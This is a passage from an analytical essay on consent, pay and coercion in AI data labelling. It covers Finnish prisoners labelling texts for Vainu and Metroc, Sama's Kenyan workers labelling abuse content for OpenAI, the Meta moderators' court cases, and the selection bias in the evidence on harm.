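The ILO committee that monitors Convention 29 allows some convict labour for companies, although the convention, read literally, seems to rule it out altogether. The committee reasons that if a prisoner really volunteers, the work does not meet the convention's definition of forced labour and so needs no exemption. It therefore looks for the prisoner's formal consent, with no penalty for refusing, and for pay and conditions close to those of free workers in the same job.

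Pay serves here as evidence of consent. A prisoner's signature proves little when the person asking for it has power over him. If he earns roughly what a free labeller would earn, it is easier to believe that he took the job for the same reasons a free labeller would. Philosophers usually treat low pay as a sign of exploitation, but the ILO committee also treats it as a reason to doubt consent.

Several governments reject this test, including those of Australia, Austria, Germany, Russia and the United Kingdom, but the ILO has not changed its position. The British government argues that a company running a prison under contract stands in for the state and may require prisoners to work just as the state may. Others argue that prison work is now meant to rehabilitate prisoners, and that states cannot provide enough training and job experience without companies. They also say that the convention's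 drafters were concerned with businesses that profited from cheap convict labour, whereas governments now often pay businesses to provide services in prisons.

Jarman and Heard think the distinction between public and private prison work is misplaced. They know of no evidence that companies are more likely than public bodies to exploit prisoners, and most prison work is cooking, cleaning and maintenance for the prison itself. A prisoner made to scrub floors unpaid, under threat of isolation, is no better off when no company profits from the work.

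That argument is a good reason to protect people who work for the state, but not a good reason to remove protection from those who work for companies. Businesses that used prison labour have made illicit payments to prison officials and lobbied for harsher sentences, which maintained their supply of workers. A company that has to pay ordinary wages has less reason to do either. The National Commission used similar reasoning in 1976 when it suggested that research sponsors should not save money by choosing prisoners.

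The test has another weakness, which wages alone would not fix. Jarman and Heard point out that most prisoners will accept even unpaid work with no long-term benefit if the alternative is a day in a cell. A rule that prisoners must volunteer therefore protects them very little unless the prison also gives them something else to do.

### Penalties, privileges and idle days

For her book *Coerced* (2020), the American sociologist Erin Hatton interviewed prisoners, welfare recipients on compulsory work schemes, college athletes and graduate students, and called what they had in common "status coercion". A prison officer can dismiss a prisoner from a job, as an ordinary manager can, but can also take away the prisoner's good standing, and with it visits, purchases from the prison shop and a better chance of parole. The term also fits migrants whose work permits are tied to one employer.

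Penal Reform International interviewed 20 former prisoners from several countries, 11 of them women. One said that people who refused to work could lose their television, time with other prisoners and the right to spend money at the canteen, and that officers treated them badly. The same person said that "while work isn't supposed to be compulsory it definitely isn't voluntary". Another recalled staff giving negative points to people who were too ill or disabled to do the job. Penal Reform International's guide also cites reports of heavier penalties in the United States, where prisoners who decline work can face solitary confinement or lose family visits and sentence reductions, and in Viet Nam, where guards have reportedly beaten prisoners who missed their quotas.

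Prisons can often fill jobs without punishing anyone. According to Jarman and Heard, work is scarce and conditions are harsh, so many prisoners prefer almost any job to staying in a cell. Several of the former prisoners said they had worked mainly to have something to do.

Small sums can also matter a lot to people who have to buy soap and phone calls at prison prices. In England and Wales, the minimum pay for a working prisoner was £4 a week in 2023, the same as in 2002. One former prisoner interviewed by Penal Reform International had earned about €1 a day and paid €2 a week for a television, which left about €3 a week for groceries. A labelling job that paid €2 a day would roughly double that prisoner's earnings, though the pay would still be low.

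Some prisons reward work with a shorter sentence. Brazilian prisoners can shorten their sentences by one day for every three days of work or study, and in December 2024, 47% of those working received this reduction but no wage. Early release is probably harder to refuse than money, and it was the incentive that most troubled the judges in *Kaimowitz*.

Most of the people Penal Reform International interviewed said that prisoners generally want jobs, and they often complained that there were too few. One described a men's prison that held 2,000 people in space for 800, with about one job for every five prisoners. Some prisoners hoped to learn skills so that they could support their children. In one country, prison staff told a woman's husband that she could work as a librarian if he paid them $500. The guide's 20 interviewees are too few to show how common these experiences are, but former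 prisoners could criticise prison staff without still having to live with them.

Prisoners' eagerness to work is a good reason not to ban prison work, since a ban would leave many of them with nothing to do. It is weaker evidence that they freely chose their particular job. A prisoner who would label torture videos to get out of his cell for three hours might refuse if he could spend the time in a classroom. Judging his consent requires knowing what the prison offers people who do not work, and whether staff keep them locked up because they are short of officers or because they want to fill the workshop. On Zimmerman's account, only the second reason would make the prison's offer coercive.

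### Vainu's pilot

Finnish prisons have twice introduced AI data labelling as prison work. The fullest account of the first scheme is a chapter by Tuukka Lehtiniemi and Minna Ruckenstein, researchers at the University of Helsinki, in *Everyday Automation* (2022), edited by Pink, Berg and colleagues.

Vainu, a Helsinki company, sells information about businesses to other companies' sales teams. Its software extracts facts from news articles, financial statements and websites, and people label the text it does not recognise. Vainu bought labels through Amazon Mechanical Turk but could not find enough Finnish speakers there, because Finnish welfare benefits make such badly paid work unattractive. It had used interns for some of the Finnish texts. Agency staff or freelancers would have cost more, but Lehtiniemi and Ruckenstein report that the main difficulty was that a temporary team would have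 worked only in batches, while Vainu wanted many workers available at all times.

Tuomas Rasila, one of Vainu's founders, saw that prisons were full of Finnish speakers with free time. Prisoners are always available because they cannot leave, and this would remain part of their appeal even if companies had to pay them full wages.

The pilot began in March 2019 and ran for 15 months in closed prisons in Helsinki and Turku. A few dozen prisoners in three wards took part. *Prisoners involved in the development of artificial intelligence* (Rahkila, 2019), a presentation by a specialist at the prison service, describes their tasks. In one, they highlighted organisations, places, people's names and job titles in different colours. They had to consider the context, because "the city of Helsinki" is an organisation, not a place, in a sentence about the city hiring 1,000 summer workers. In another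 task, several prisoners each judged whether the same article was about one company buying another.

The laptops could open only Vainu's application. Prisoners logged in with codes staff gave them, so Vainu could see each completed task but not who had done it. The company told the researchers that it was interested only in the finished labels and did not know how the prisons organised the work.

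Finnish law expects people in closed prisons to take part in some activity, but they can choose between work, courses, training and rehabilitation programmes. Prisoners who labelled data received the higher of two daily allowances, €4.62, usually for no more than a few hours' work. Vainu paid the prison service for each task, at rates similar to those on online platforms, but prisoners received the same allowance however many tasks they finished.

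These arrangements look fairly good for consent. A prisoner who disliked labelling could take a course instead, so refusing the work did not leave him with nothing to do. The allowance was the same as for some other prison jobs, which makes undue inducement unlikely, and a review board applying the American rules in Subpart C would have little reason to object to the amount. It is less clear whether prisoners could refuse every activity without a penalty, but that affects their freedom to avoid labelling less than their freedom to do nothing.

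The scheme does worse on the ILO's test. The ILO applies that test to public prisons that produce goods or services for companies under contract, as the Finnish prisons did. For a three-hour day, €4.62 comes to €1.54 an hour, far below an ordinary Finnish wage. Pia Puolakka, who manages digital services for the prison service, has defended the allowance by arguing that prisoners do not pay for food or housing. That helps explain how prisoners can manage on so little, but it does not bring their terms closer to a free worker's.

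### What the quality of the labels shows

Vainu's staff were pleasantly surprised by the prisoners' work, which was better than they had learned to expect from Mechanical Turk. The company did not publish error rates or have both groups label the same texts, so it is hard to say how large the difference was or what caused it. The prisoners knew Finnish and Finnish institutions, and they had no financial reason to rush because finishing more tasks did not earn them more. A prison counsellor recalled women working silently at their computers and asking one another for help when they got stuck.

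The result is evidence that captive workers don't necessarily produce careless labels. But whether "Helsinki" refers to the city as an employer in a given sentence can be checked, and a prisoner gains nothing by guessing which answer a supervisor would prefer.

Conformity bias could affect answers more easily if prisoners labelled harmful content. Officers watched the prisoners as they worked, and staff had issued their login codes. Suppose a prisoner was asked whether an insult aimed at prison guards was abusive or merely rude. He might choose "abusive" because a guard was in the room, or because he thought staff could trace the answer to him. Other prisoners in the ward would have the same reasons to choose it, so collecting several answers to each question would not correct this bias.

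### Who spoke for the prisoners

Prison officials wanted labelling to help inmates who could not easily join a workshop. They introduced it first in a women's ward of a mostly male prison. They also considered it suitable for young people in adult prisons and for people in isolation, such as sex offenders who had asked to be kept apart. The officials thought reading and interpreting text would challenge people more than putting screws in boxes. They told the researchers about a woman from an ethnic minority who had never used a computer before, but who came to enjoy the news articles and liked being able to say she had helped to create AI.

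Lehtiniemi and Ruckenstein heard this story from staff at Vainu and in the prison service. They had permits to interview and observe inside the prisons, but the COVID-19 pandemic closed them to visitors. They acknowledge that the hopes they recorded were mainly other people's hopes for the prisoners. Officials can know a lot about whether a scheme runs well, but they can't easily tell whether someone joined it to please them.

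The pilot ended suddenly in the summer of 2020. Vainu, unlike the prisoners, could leave whenever it liked, and its new managers decided that the prison project was not part of the company's core business. The prison service, which had already trained supervisors in other prisons, could not persuade them to continue.

### Metroc and the later programme

In April 2022, the Prison and Probation Service of Finland signed an agreement with Metroc, a Finnish company that sells data on construction projects. The service's *Development of artificial intelligence to be started in prisons* announced a one-year pilot with 12 workstations across the Helsinki, Hämeenlinna, Sukeva and Turku prisons. Metroc first taught prisoners the basics of the construction industry. The prisoners then read documents and answered questions such as whether a text included an approved building permit or showed that a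 contractor had been chosen for a project.

A year later, the Prison and Probation Service of Finland reported in *University of Helsinki starts research on prisoners train artificial intelligence* that everyone involved was satisfied. Eleven women had taken part at Hämeenlinna. Some prisoners later took the University of Helsinki's introductory AI course, and Justice Trends' *Smart Prison* describes inmates at one prison completing it in small study groups. None of these accounts gives figures on whether participants later found work or stayed out of prison, so the programme's main justification is reasonable but unproven.

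The University of Helsinki's new research plan included talking with the prisoners. In a September 2024 Euronews article, *Prisoners in Finland are being employed as data labellers to improve accuracy*, Min quoted an inmate who used the name Robin. Robin had chosen the work to do something meaningful, learn about AI and earn money. It had brought some rhythm to everyday life, but Robin found labelling boring and preferred physical work. The pay had started at €3 a day and risen to €4.62.

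Robin never spoke to the journalist. The prison service passed on the questions, translated the answers and emailed them back. The word "boring" is some evidence that officials did not remove every criticism, but a prisoner with a serious complaint might not have raised it in answers that officials would read. Satu Rahkila, who coordinated the programme for the prison service, told Min that most prisoners who tried the work had wanted to continue.

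The programme has remained small. Metroc's own staff, including its founder, also label documents. Lehtiniemi told Min that Finnish companies needing large amounts of data would have to look elsewhere, because the prison work was meant for rehabilitation and there were too few prisoners. Finland had 2,748 prisoners in 2019. In June 2026, the Prison and Probation Service of Finland's *Work and studies* page still listed AI training as a recent addition to prison work, but it did not name a company or give the number of participants.

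### From building permits to harmful content

The Finnish prisoners labelled business and construction texts, not harmful content. Lehtiniemi and Ruckenstein call it "unthinkable" that the prisons would have inmates sort through violent or pornographic material. Penal Reform International mentions AI labelling in Finnish prisons but doesn't mention harmful content. Neither the Birkbeck study nor the Finnish accounts document any prison that has inmates label such content.

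A prison where inmates label harmful content could still exist. Penal Reform International found that many countries cannot supply basic figures on how many prisoners work, and AI developers seldom disclose who their vendors recruit, so a small scheme could easily go unnoticed. For now, harmful-content labelling in prisons is a possibility to guard against, but the evidence does not show that it is an existing industry.

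When a magazine reported on the Finnish programme, a Human Rights Watch researcher was worried less about the texts that prisoners were labelling than about the precedent. The researcher feared that if companies came to see prisoners as an untapped source of labour, little would stop them from sending traumatic material too.

In *What if it doesn't go wrong when prisoners train AI?*, Lehtiniemi quoted this warning and replied that existing rules would prevent what it described, just as similar rules already prevent companies from making prisoners handle toxic materials with bare hands. A Finnish prison has its own policies and values, which technology companies cannot change to suit themselves. Kenyan workers had seen psychologically harmful content while helping to train ChatGPT, but he argued that Finnish prison rules would keep such content out. He still wanted people to monitor AI projects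 in prisons closely.

His reply is persuasive about Finland's two schemes. The prison service considered whether the texts were safe for inmates and the AI's purpose was acceptable, and it kept the work small because the aim was rehabilitation.

The comparison with toxic materials undermines his argument when it is applied to other countries. Penal Reform International reports that some prisoners handle toxic substances without training or protective equipment. One former prisoner cleaned with harsh chemicals that damaged her skin, and had to ask her family to bring protective gear. Prisons that don't provide protective equipment are unlikely to provide counselling for people who read about torture. The warning about precedent is strongest for such prisons, because a government could cite Finland's good reputation while copying only its use of prisoners to label data.

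Even in Finland, the protection described in these accounts depends largely on officials' judgment. They consider both the safety of the material and the purpose of the AI. For a harmful-content filter, the texts would be much more disturbing than building permits, but detecting threats against children is a better cause than helping sales teams. Officials who had tried hard to keep Vainu might find such a proposal tempting, particularly if it came with training and a modern image.

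A company that needed labels for Finnish threats or hate speech would also face the shortage of Finnish speakers on labelling platforms. Vainu's managers had discussed, half seriously, a general platform that would send labelling tasks to places where people had spare time. Labels in a smaller language can also come from volunteers, like those who rated Polish texts for *Bielik Guard*, but those volunteers could stop whenever they liked.

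Harmful content would also be unsuitable for some of the prisoners the Finnish scheme was meant to help. Penal Reform International notes that many prisoners have histories of physical or sexual abuse, and descriptions of abuse could distress them badly. Part of the work's appeal was that prisoners in isolation could do it alone in their cells, but nobody would be with them if a text brought back something that had happened to them. Some prisoners in isolation are sex offenders, and a prison would have obvious reasons not to give them sexual material to read. Oğuz Alyanak, an anthropologist who studies working conditions in the AI industry, told Min that in strictly regulated places such as prisons, the restrictions that keep companies under control also make it harder for outsiders to learn when something has gone wrong.

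## Field reports on poor, migrant and displaced workers who label harmful content

From November 2021 to March 2022, Sama, an outsourcing company based in San Francisco, paid about three dozen employees in Nairobi to label descriptions of torture or child abuse for OpenAI. Researchers have not documented any prison where inmates do this work. Sama's employees could resign whenever they liked, but it is less clear what they knew when they took the work or what they would have lost by stopping.

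### Sama's labelling for OpenAI

The fullest account is Perrigo's *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (2023), an investigation for TIME. Perrigo read hundreds of pages of the two companies' internal documents, including payslips, and interviewed four of the workers, who stayed anonymous because they feared for their livelihoods. His evidence on contracts and pay is strong, but his account of what the job was like relies on those four interviews, which covered roughly one worker in nine.

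OpenAI wanted labelled examples of violence, hate speech and sexual abuse to train a detector, which it later built into ChatGPT. It sent Sama tens of thousands of passages, some of them graphic descriptions of child sexual abuse, murder, suicide or torture. Sama divided the workers into three teams, one for each subject. All four workers Perrigo interviewed said the work had mentally scarred them, and one had recurring visions of a scene he had read.

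OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour under three contracts worth about $200,000. Junior labellers, who made up most of the teams, earned a basic salary of 21,000 Kenyan shillings ($170) a month, plus about $70 for handling explicit material. With commission for speed and accuracy, they took home between $1.32 and $1.44 an hour after tax. The senior workers who checked their labels could take home up to $2. Sama gave a higher range of $1.46 to $3.74, but declined to say which jobs paid the most.

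OpenAI's rate was therefore six to nine times what the workers received. Sama replied that the $12.50 also had to cover its premises, staff benefits, quality analysts and team leaders. So the difference was not all profit, and nobody can say how fairly the companies and workers shared the gains without seeing Sama's accounts. The wages were low even for Nairobi, where the legal minimum for a receptionist was $1.52 an hour. (Minimum wages are usually stated before tax, so the true gap was probably smaller than these figures suggest.)

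Three workers said Sama expected them to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama put the figure at 70. The passages ran from about 100 words to well over 1,000. A worker would have had nearly eight minutes per passage at 70 a shift, but just over two minutes at 250, which is too little time for most people to read 1,000 words.

Some passages needed that time. One labeller was unsure how to classify an explicit story that began with a rape and later showed the victim responding. She asked OpenAI's researchers whether it counted as sexual violence, but the document Perrigo saw records no reply. Without an answer, she would have had to rely on her own judgment or guess OpenAI's view. The commission for accuracy gave her a reason to guess OpenAI's view, because a senior colleague would check her label. Nobody has compared Sama's labels with those of workers on a fixed wage,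 so the size of any conformity bias is unknown.

### What the workers and companies dispute

In July 2023, four former workers on the project petitioned Kenya's parliament to investigate it. They said that nobody had properly explained the work before they signed their contracts and that they had not received adequate psychological support. OpenAI had already told Perrigo it understood that Sama offered individual counselling, limited workers' exposure to explicit content and let them opt out of any work without penalty. The table shows how each dispute relates to consent.

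| Disputed fact | Workers' account | Companies' account | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Nobody properly explained the material before they signed | OpenAI understood that specially trained workers would handle it | Whether they were informed |
| Daily load | 150 to 250 passages | Sama: 70 passages. OpenAI: it set no targets | Whether they knew how much they would have to read |
| Opting out | They needed the income | OpenAI understood that there was no penalty | Whether continuing was voluntary |
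| Counselling | Rare and unhelpful; two were offered only group sessions | Sama: individual and group sessions, with therapists always available | Mainly the firm's duty of care |
| Pay | $1.32 to $2 an hour | Sama: $1.46 to $3.74 an hour | Mainly exploitation |

OpenAI was describing its "previous understanding" of what Sama did. This shows what OpenAI believed, but not that anyone in Nairobi told the labellers they could refuse a passage. The managers at Sama and OpenAI could both have been sincere even if a labeller with a quota didn't know she could skip anything.

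The dispute over whether workers were warned about the content matters most for their initial consent. Someone who signs up for "data labelling" and then receives stories of child abuse has not agreed to read them. But she will know what the job involves within a day or two, and if she stays for four months, she can't plausibly be called uninformed. By then her household may rely on the wage, so whether her consent is valid depends on whether she can stop.

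The $70 bonus made up about 29% of a junior labeller's combined basic salary and bonus. When the project ended, most of the workers moved to other tasks and lost it. If a worker who opted out would also have lost it, she would have had to give up more than a quarter of her income to stop reading about abuse. Sama could still have truthfully said that it imposed no penalty, because the bonus was extra pay for explicit material. A firm that wanted opting out to be a real choice could keep paying the bonus for a month or two after a worker moved to other tasks.

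Poor counselling does not in itself invalidate consent, but untreated trauma may make a worker less able to judge whether she should continue. One worker told Perrigo that Sama's managers had repeatedly refused requests for individual sessions. Sama denied that workers could get only group sessions. Appointment records could probably settle this by showing how many of the three dozen workers saw a therapist alone and how long they had waited.

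### The early end of the contracts

In February 2022, Sama began a separate pilot to collect sexual and violent images for OpenAI. It delivered 1,400 images, and OpenAI paid $787.50. A billing document listed some of them under OpenAI's code for child sexual abuse. Sama said OpenAI did not send instructions covering illegal categories until after the work began. OpenAI said there had been a miscommunication, and that it had never wanted such images and had not opened them. Whichever company was at fault, employees who agree to collect lawful images have not agreed to collect illegal ones.

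Within weeks, Sama cancelled all its work for OpenAI, eight months early, and gave the image request as its reason. Four employees said their managers instead cited bad publicity from an article TIME had published on 14 February about Sama's moderators for Facebook. Three days after it appeared, Sama's chief executive told senior colleagues that the company would wind down the OpenAI work.

Human resources staff told the labellers that Sama no longer wanted to expose them to dangerous content. One recalled answering that "it was a way to provide for our families". Some lost their jobs altogether. The labellers' reaction is good evidence that they preferred the work to whatever else they could get, and it supports the case for improving such contracts instead of cancelling them. It does not show that their alternatives were acceptable, because people also object to losing a bad job when they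 have nothing to replace it with.

### Facebook moderators recruited from abroad

The Nairobi moderators in TIME's earlier article reviewed Facebook posts so that Meta could remove those that broke its rules. Their job was different from the labellers', and their lawsuits do not concern AI training. Their cases are still relevant to labellers because the moderators had the same employer, saw similar material and in many cases had moved to Kenya for the work. *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) describes one moderator who had taught science to university students in his own country.

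Daniel Motaung, a South African, sued Meta and Sama in May 2022. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya*, he said he earned about $2.20 an hour for reviewing posts that included beheadings and child abuse, and that the job adverts had not warned applicants about such extreme content. His suit alleges forced labour, human trafficking and union busting, according to MediaWell, a research digest citing TIME. Sama had dismissed him in 2019 after he led more than 100 colleagues in an attempted strike. Sama called his allegations "disappointing and inaccurate" and says it dismissed him lawfully.

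A misleading advert does more harm when the job is in another country. An applicant who lives in Nairobi and discovers on his first day that he must watch beheadings can go home and look for other work, but one who gave up a job and a flat in Johannesburg has lost much of what he would have gone back to. If Motaung's allegation is true, he agreed to move without knowing something about the job that might well have kept him at home.

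The larger case began after Meta closed its moderation centre at Sama in January 2023. *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts*, Nothias's overview of the litigation, reports that more than 200 people lost their jobs and many were left without work permits. About 185 moderators eventually joined a petition in which they called the redundancies a sham. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, they alleged that Majorel, the contractor that took over the work, was discriminating against former Sama employees and that Meta had told Majorel not to hire them.

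A permit that ends with the job makes it harder to quit, but the state sets that rule, whereas Meta would be responsible for the alleged instruction to Majorel. If moderators could have moved to Majorel and kept a legal basis for staying in Kenya, then blocking that move would count as coercion on Zimmerman's account, much as a blacklist would. Nobody has yet proved in court that Meta gave the instruction.

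Forced labour would be harder to establish, because it requires both a threat of penalty and work the person did not offer voluntarily. A deceptive advert is relevant to whether a moderator volunteered, and the loss of a permit is relevant to the penalty, but a supervisor who merely lets the law take effect has not obviously threatened anyone. The claim would be much stronger if a witness could show that supervisors had used the permits to stop people from resigning or organising.

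### What Kenyan courts have decided

Most of the rulings so far concern whether Kenya's labour court can hear the cases against Meta. Meta argued that it was a foreign company with no business presence in Kenya and had never employed the moderators, whose contracts were with Sama. In February 2023 a judge refused to remove Meta from Motaung's case, and in April another judge refused to strike out the larger petition.

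In June 2023, a third judge went further and described Meta as the moderators' "principal" employer, partly because they used its software and worked to its performance measures, according to DW's *Kenya*. He also ordered medical and psychiatric care for them and suspended the dismissals. The parties then tried mediation, but eNCA's *Sacked Kenya moderators say mediation with Meta collapses* reported that it failed. In December 2023, the labour court declined to hold Meta in contempt for its handling of the earlier orders.

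In September 2024, Kenya's Court of Appeal set aside the orders made in the June 2023 ruling, so descriptions of that ruling as a lasting victory are out of date. The Citizen's *Court of Appeal rules Facebook owner can be sued in Kenyan courts* reported that the appeal judges thought the labour judge had issued final orders at a preliminary stage. The judges also said it was unfair to make orders about the contracts before hearing the companies' side, according to Muthoni's *Loss and win for Meta and moderators* (2024).

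On the same day, in *Meta Platforms, Inc & 2 others v Motaung & 186 others* (Kenya Law, 2024), the appeal judges dismissed Meta's attempt to get out of the two cases. They held that a full trial would have to decide whether Meta employed the moderators, whether it did business in Kenya and whether any violations took place there, and they deliberately left these questions of fact unanswered. The moderators had won the right to present their evidence, but no judge had accepted it.

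Mwananchi's *Kenyan judge declines to suspend case against Facebook* reported that Meta planned to go to the Supreme Court and that the labour court refused to pause the larger case in the meantime. The labour court was due to rule on both petitions on 12 February 2026 but postponed the rulings, according to Capital FM (2026). One of the moderators said the delays were adding to the psychological harm.

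The dispute was still open in mid-November 2026. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026) reported that the Oversight Lab, a human rights group, was calling for compensation and for investigations of the companies involved. *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* (Muthoni) reports that another 30 former moderators have sued Meta and Sama for 3.6 billion shillings. As of early December 2026, there were no reports of a court deciding whether anyone had deceived, trafficked or forced the moderators to work. *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026) describes another case against Meta, but it concerns the effects of Facebook posts on Ethiopians, not working conditions.

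### Whether the jobs beat local alternatives

Sama says it has helped more than 50,000 people out of poverty through impact sourcing, the industry's term for deliberately hiring disadvantaged people for outsourced work. A randomised evaluation in Nairobi by the economists David Atkin, Antoinette Schoar and Kira Wahnschafft supports a more modest claim. People who received Sama's training and a referral for a job there later earned more and had less unemployment than a comparison group. The evaluation covered ordinary digital work and did not test whether people were better off after months of reading about abuse.

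Researchers from the University of Oxford and elsewhere gave a less flattering account in *The Poverty of Ethical AI* (Muldoon, Cant and colleagues, 2023). They did fieldwork at three of Sama's centres in Kenya and Uganda, then held online interviews. Workers described low wages, insecure employment, strict discipline and gender-based harassment. The centres mostly annotated images for computer vision, so the study is evidence about Sama as an employer but not much evidence about the effects of disturbing texts. Workers could resign, but they would have given up a formal job where such jobs were scarce.

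These findings are compatible. A job can raise someone's income while her employer keeps her on insecure terms because he knows she has few other options. Insecurity may also affect the labels, since a labeller whose contract is up for renewal has a reason not to argue with the person who checks her work, whether she is outlining cars or deciding what counts as a threat.

The workers' collective demands suggest that many wanted to keep the jobs and improve them. In May 2023, more than 150 people who had moderated content for Meta, ByteDance and OpenAI formed a union to seek better conditions. Kenya's government also wants outsourcing work, and Gathimba argues that it has in effect taken Meta's side. Its eagerness is understandable, because many jobs can depend on a single client. Sama announced 1,108 layoffs in Nairobi in April 2026 after losing a Meta contract, according to Capital FM's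 *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026).

Paying a good local wage also does not resolve every complaint about consent. If the four petitioners are right that they received no proper warning, Sama could not rebut that complaint by showing that they earned more than they would have elsewhere.

### Venezuelans, refugees and student interns

Outside Kenya, journalists and academics have described several groups who label data because they have few other choices or cannot easily leave. In most documented cases, the material they labeled was harmless.

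Many Venezuelans turned to online data work as their currency collapsed, because the platforms paid in dollars. Karen Hao and Andrea Paola Hernández interviewed some of them for *How the AI Industry Profits from Catastrophe* (2022). One woman who had moved to Colombia arranged her days and nights around tasks that appeared without warning and went to whoever claimed them first. Much of the work in their account involved ordinary material, such as street scenes for driverless cars. Workers also handled private material. In a separate investigation the same year, Eileen Guo found that gig workers in Venezuela had shared images taken inside people's homes by test versions of a robot vacuum cleaner, including one of a woman on the toilet. This seriously wronged the woman, but it's a different problem from exposing labellers to depictions of torture.

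A Venezuelan labeller could quit without asking anyone's permission, but she would lose an income in dollars that local employers could seldom match. Her situation is much like that of the unemployed woman offered $2 an hour. Her case differs in that the platform could also close her account, so she might have to accept its answer about a disputed label even when she thought it was wrong.

Refugees have labelled data in camps and in cities. In *Work Without the Worker* (2021), the writer Phil Jones describes people at Dadaab, a huge camp in Kenya, labelling videos, transcribing audio and teaching software to recognise cats. For *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020), Milagros Miceli, Martin Schuessler and Tianling Yang studied image annotation at firms in Argentina and Bulgaria. The Bulgarian firm employed refugees from the Middle East. The work again did not involve harmful content.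 The researchers found that clients and managers largely decided how annotators should interpret the images, and that annotators tended to accept this as normal.

The two groups of refugees had different options if they quit. Someone in Sofia with permission to work could look for another employer. Kenya has long required most refugees to live in designated camps and get a pass to travel, so a labeller at Dadaab could quit but could not simply move to Nairobi for a better job. The labelling company benefited because this rule kept its workers in place, though the company did not make the rule.

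Chinese vocational students have faced the most direct institutional pressure. Viola Zhou and Caiwei Chen reported for Rest of World in 2023 that schools were sending students to data annotation centres for internships they needed to graduate. Students who left early could lose their diplomas, and those who worked earned little. The reported tasks were routine annotation, and there was no sign that the schools had assigned them violent or sexual material.

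That is a heavy penalty, because the diploma represents years of other work. A school that withholds it from a student who has passed her courses but refuses to label images is acting much like the prison governor who cancels visits. It makes something she has reason to think she has earned depend on work for a third party. The school might answer that practical experience is part of the qualification. That is a fair reply if the student is studying computing and learns how training data is made, but a poor one if she is studying nursing and spends four months drawing boxes around cars.

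The captive groups in these reports mostly labelled harmless data, while poor people who could legally quit did the documented harmful-content labelling for AI. The migrant moderators in Nairobi come closest to combining captivity with harmful content, but they worked on Facebook posts. As with prisons, the absence of documented cases is weak reassurance, because a camp or school can turn outsiders away far more easily than an office in central Nairobi can, and few people inside would risk complaining to a journalist.

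### How much the work harms people

One of the few numerical measures of harm to labellers comes from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. For Welbl, Glaese and colleagues' *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), contractors rated whether text from language models was toxic. The researchers asked them at intervals how much the task was affecting their well-being compared with similar tasks without toxic language. In response, 30.2% said "much more" and 32.1% "a bit more", while 26.4% noticed no difference and 11.3% said it affected them less.

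These percentages fit a group of 53 people, 16 of whom chose "much more". Contractors usually answered several times, first after 100 annotations and then about every two and three-quarter hours. Welbl and colleagues counted only each person's most negative answer, so someone who chose "much more" once and felt fine otherwise is among the 16. This tends to overstate the harm on a typical day. But contractors could opt out of the task, and some did. If the most distressed left before answering again, their worst reactions would be missing.

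More than six in ten of the contractors said at some point that toxic text affected them worse than comparable work, a striking result given how mild the conditions were. An ethics committee had reviewed the study. The contractors received training on well-being, and DeepMind paid them for their time instead of by the item. They could divide their hours between this and other work. The researchers also limited samples with a high toxicity score to 30% of the total.

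Workers at Sama spent whole shifts reading passages chosen because they concerned sexual abuse, hatred or violence. It is reasonable to expect more harm there, but the DeepMind figures can't be used to estimate how much more. Those figures are also based on how people said they felt relative to other tasks, not on diagnoses.

Ian Kanyanya, the head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital in Nairobi, assessed 144 of the roughly 185 Facebook moderators in the larger lawsuit. The moderators' lawyers filed his reports in December 2024. According to the Guardian, he diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), along with anxiety and depression, and rated the PTSD severe or extremely severe in 81% of cases, mostly at least a year after the person had left the job.

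A consultant's assessment is much better evidence of illness than a quotation in a newspaper, but it establishes the illness more firmly than its cause. Some moderators had come from countries at war, all had lost their jobs, and many had been left without work permits, any of which could have contributed. The companies have not yet been able to challenge the reports at trial. Still, it would be surprising if months of watching killings had contributed nothing, and job loss does not easily explain the repeated accounts of intrusive images from the work.

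### Who appears in the evidence

The 144 people Kanyanya assessed had joined a lawsuit and then volunteered for an examination. People who have suffered are more likely to do both, so the rate of illness among them will probably exceed the rate among everyone who did the job. This is selection bias, and it can be large. If h is the share of a workforce that suffered serious harm, and harmed and unharmed workers join a lawsuit with probabilities s and t, then the share of claimants who suffered harm is

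hs / (hs + (1 − h)t).

If 30 of 100 labellers suffered serious harm, and 80% of them sued compared with 20% of the others, 24 harmed and 14 unharmed labellers would sue. A doctor who diagnosed all 38 correctly would find serious harm in 63% of them, about twice the 30% rate among all the labellers.

Journalism has the same weakness, because reporters looking for workers with a story to tell will hear first from those with a grievance, and editors have little use for a labeller who found the job dull but benefited from the wages. Unions recruit among dissatisfied people and have to persuade others to join. Claimants also stand to gain money if a court accepts their account. Nabiswa's *Outsourcing boom faces scrutiny over cost of digital labour* reported that more than 100 former workers were seeking accountability over working conditions, but that number doesn't show how many of their colleagues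 had no complaint.

Other kinds of selection hide harm. Perrigo's four sources spoke only on condition of anonymity, and others may have been too frightened to speak. A migrant whose permit has expired may have gone home before any lawyer found him. Some people are too ill or ashamed to describe what they read. Company surveys usually reach only current staff, who may worry about who will see their answers. The surveys leave out everyone who quit because they could not bear the work, so a firm that reports 90% satisfaction among its labellers may have surveyed only those who stayed.

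These sources are better at showing that something happened than how often it happened. A payslip can prove that Sama paid a labeller $1.32 an hour. One credible witness, backed by the advert she answered, could prove that a recruiter misled her. Neither can establish what proportion of labellers were misled or became ill.

To find that out, researchers would have to start from a complete list of workers instead of from those who came forward. Sama's payroll for late 2021 should identify everyone on the three OpenAI teams. With only about 36 people, independent researchers could try to reach all of them, including those who left, and ask what they had known before signing and whether they had ever refused a passage. The researchers could ask the same questions of Sama employees who labelled harmless images in those months for similar pay. Both groups would have worked for the same employer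 in the same city, so it would be much harder to attribute a large difference in their health to poverty alone.

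## Experiments on how working conditions change judgments

A survey of Sama's labellers could show how the work affected them, but not how low pay, distress or fear of losing the job changed their labels. Several researchers have tested how working conditions affect judgments, nearly always with people who were free to leave.

Pressure could affect labels in five ways. Workers may be careless because careful work isn't rewarded. They may be tired. They may show conformity bias by giving the answer they think the client wants. Repeated exposure to the material may change what they believe. Working conditions may also affect who takes the job and who stays, a selection effect that changes the labels even if nobody's judgment changes.

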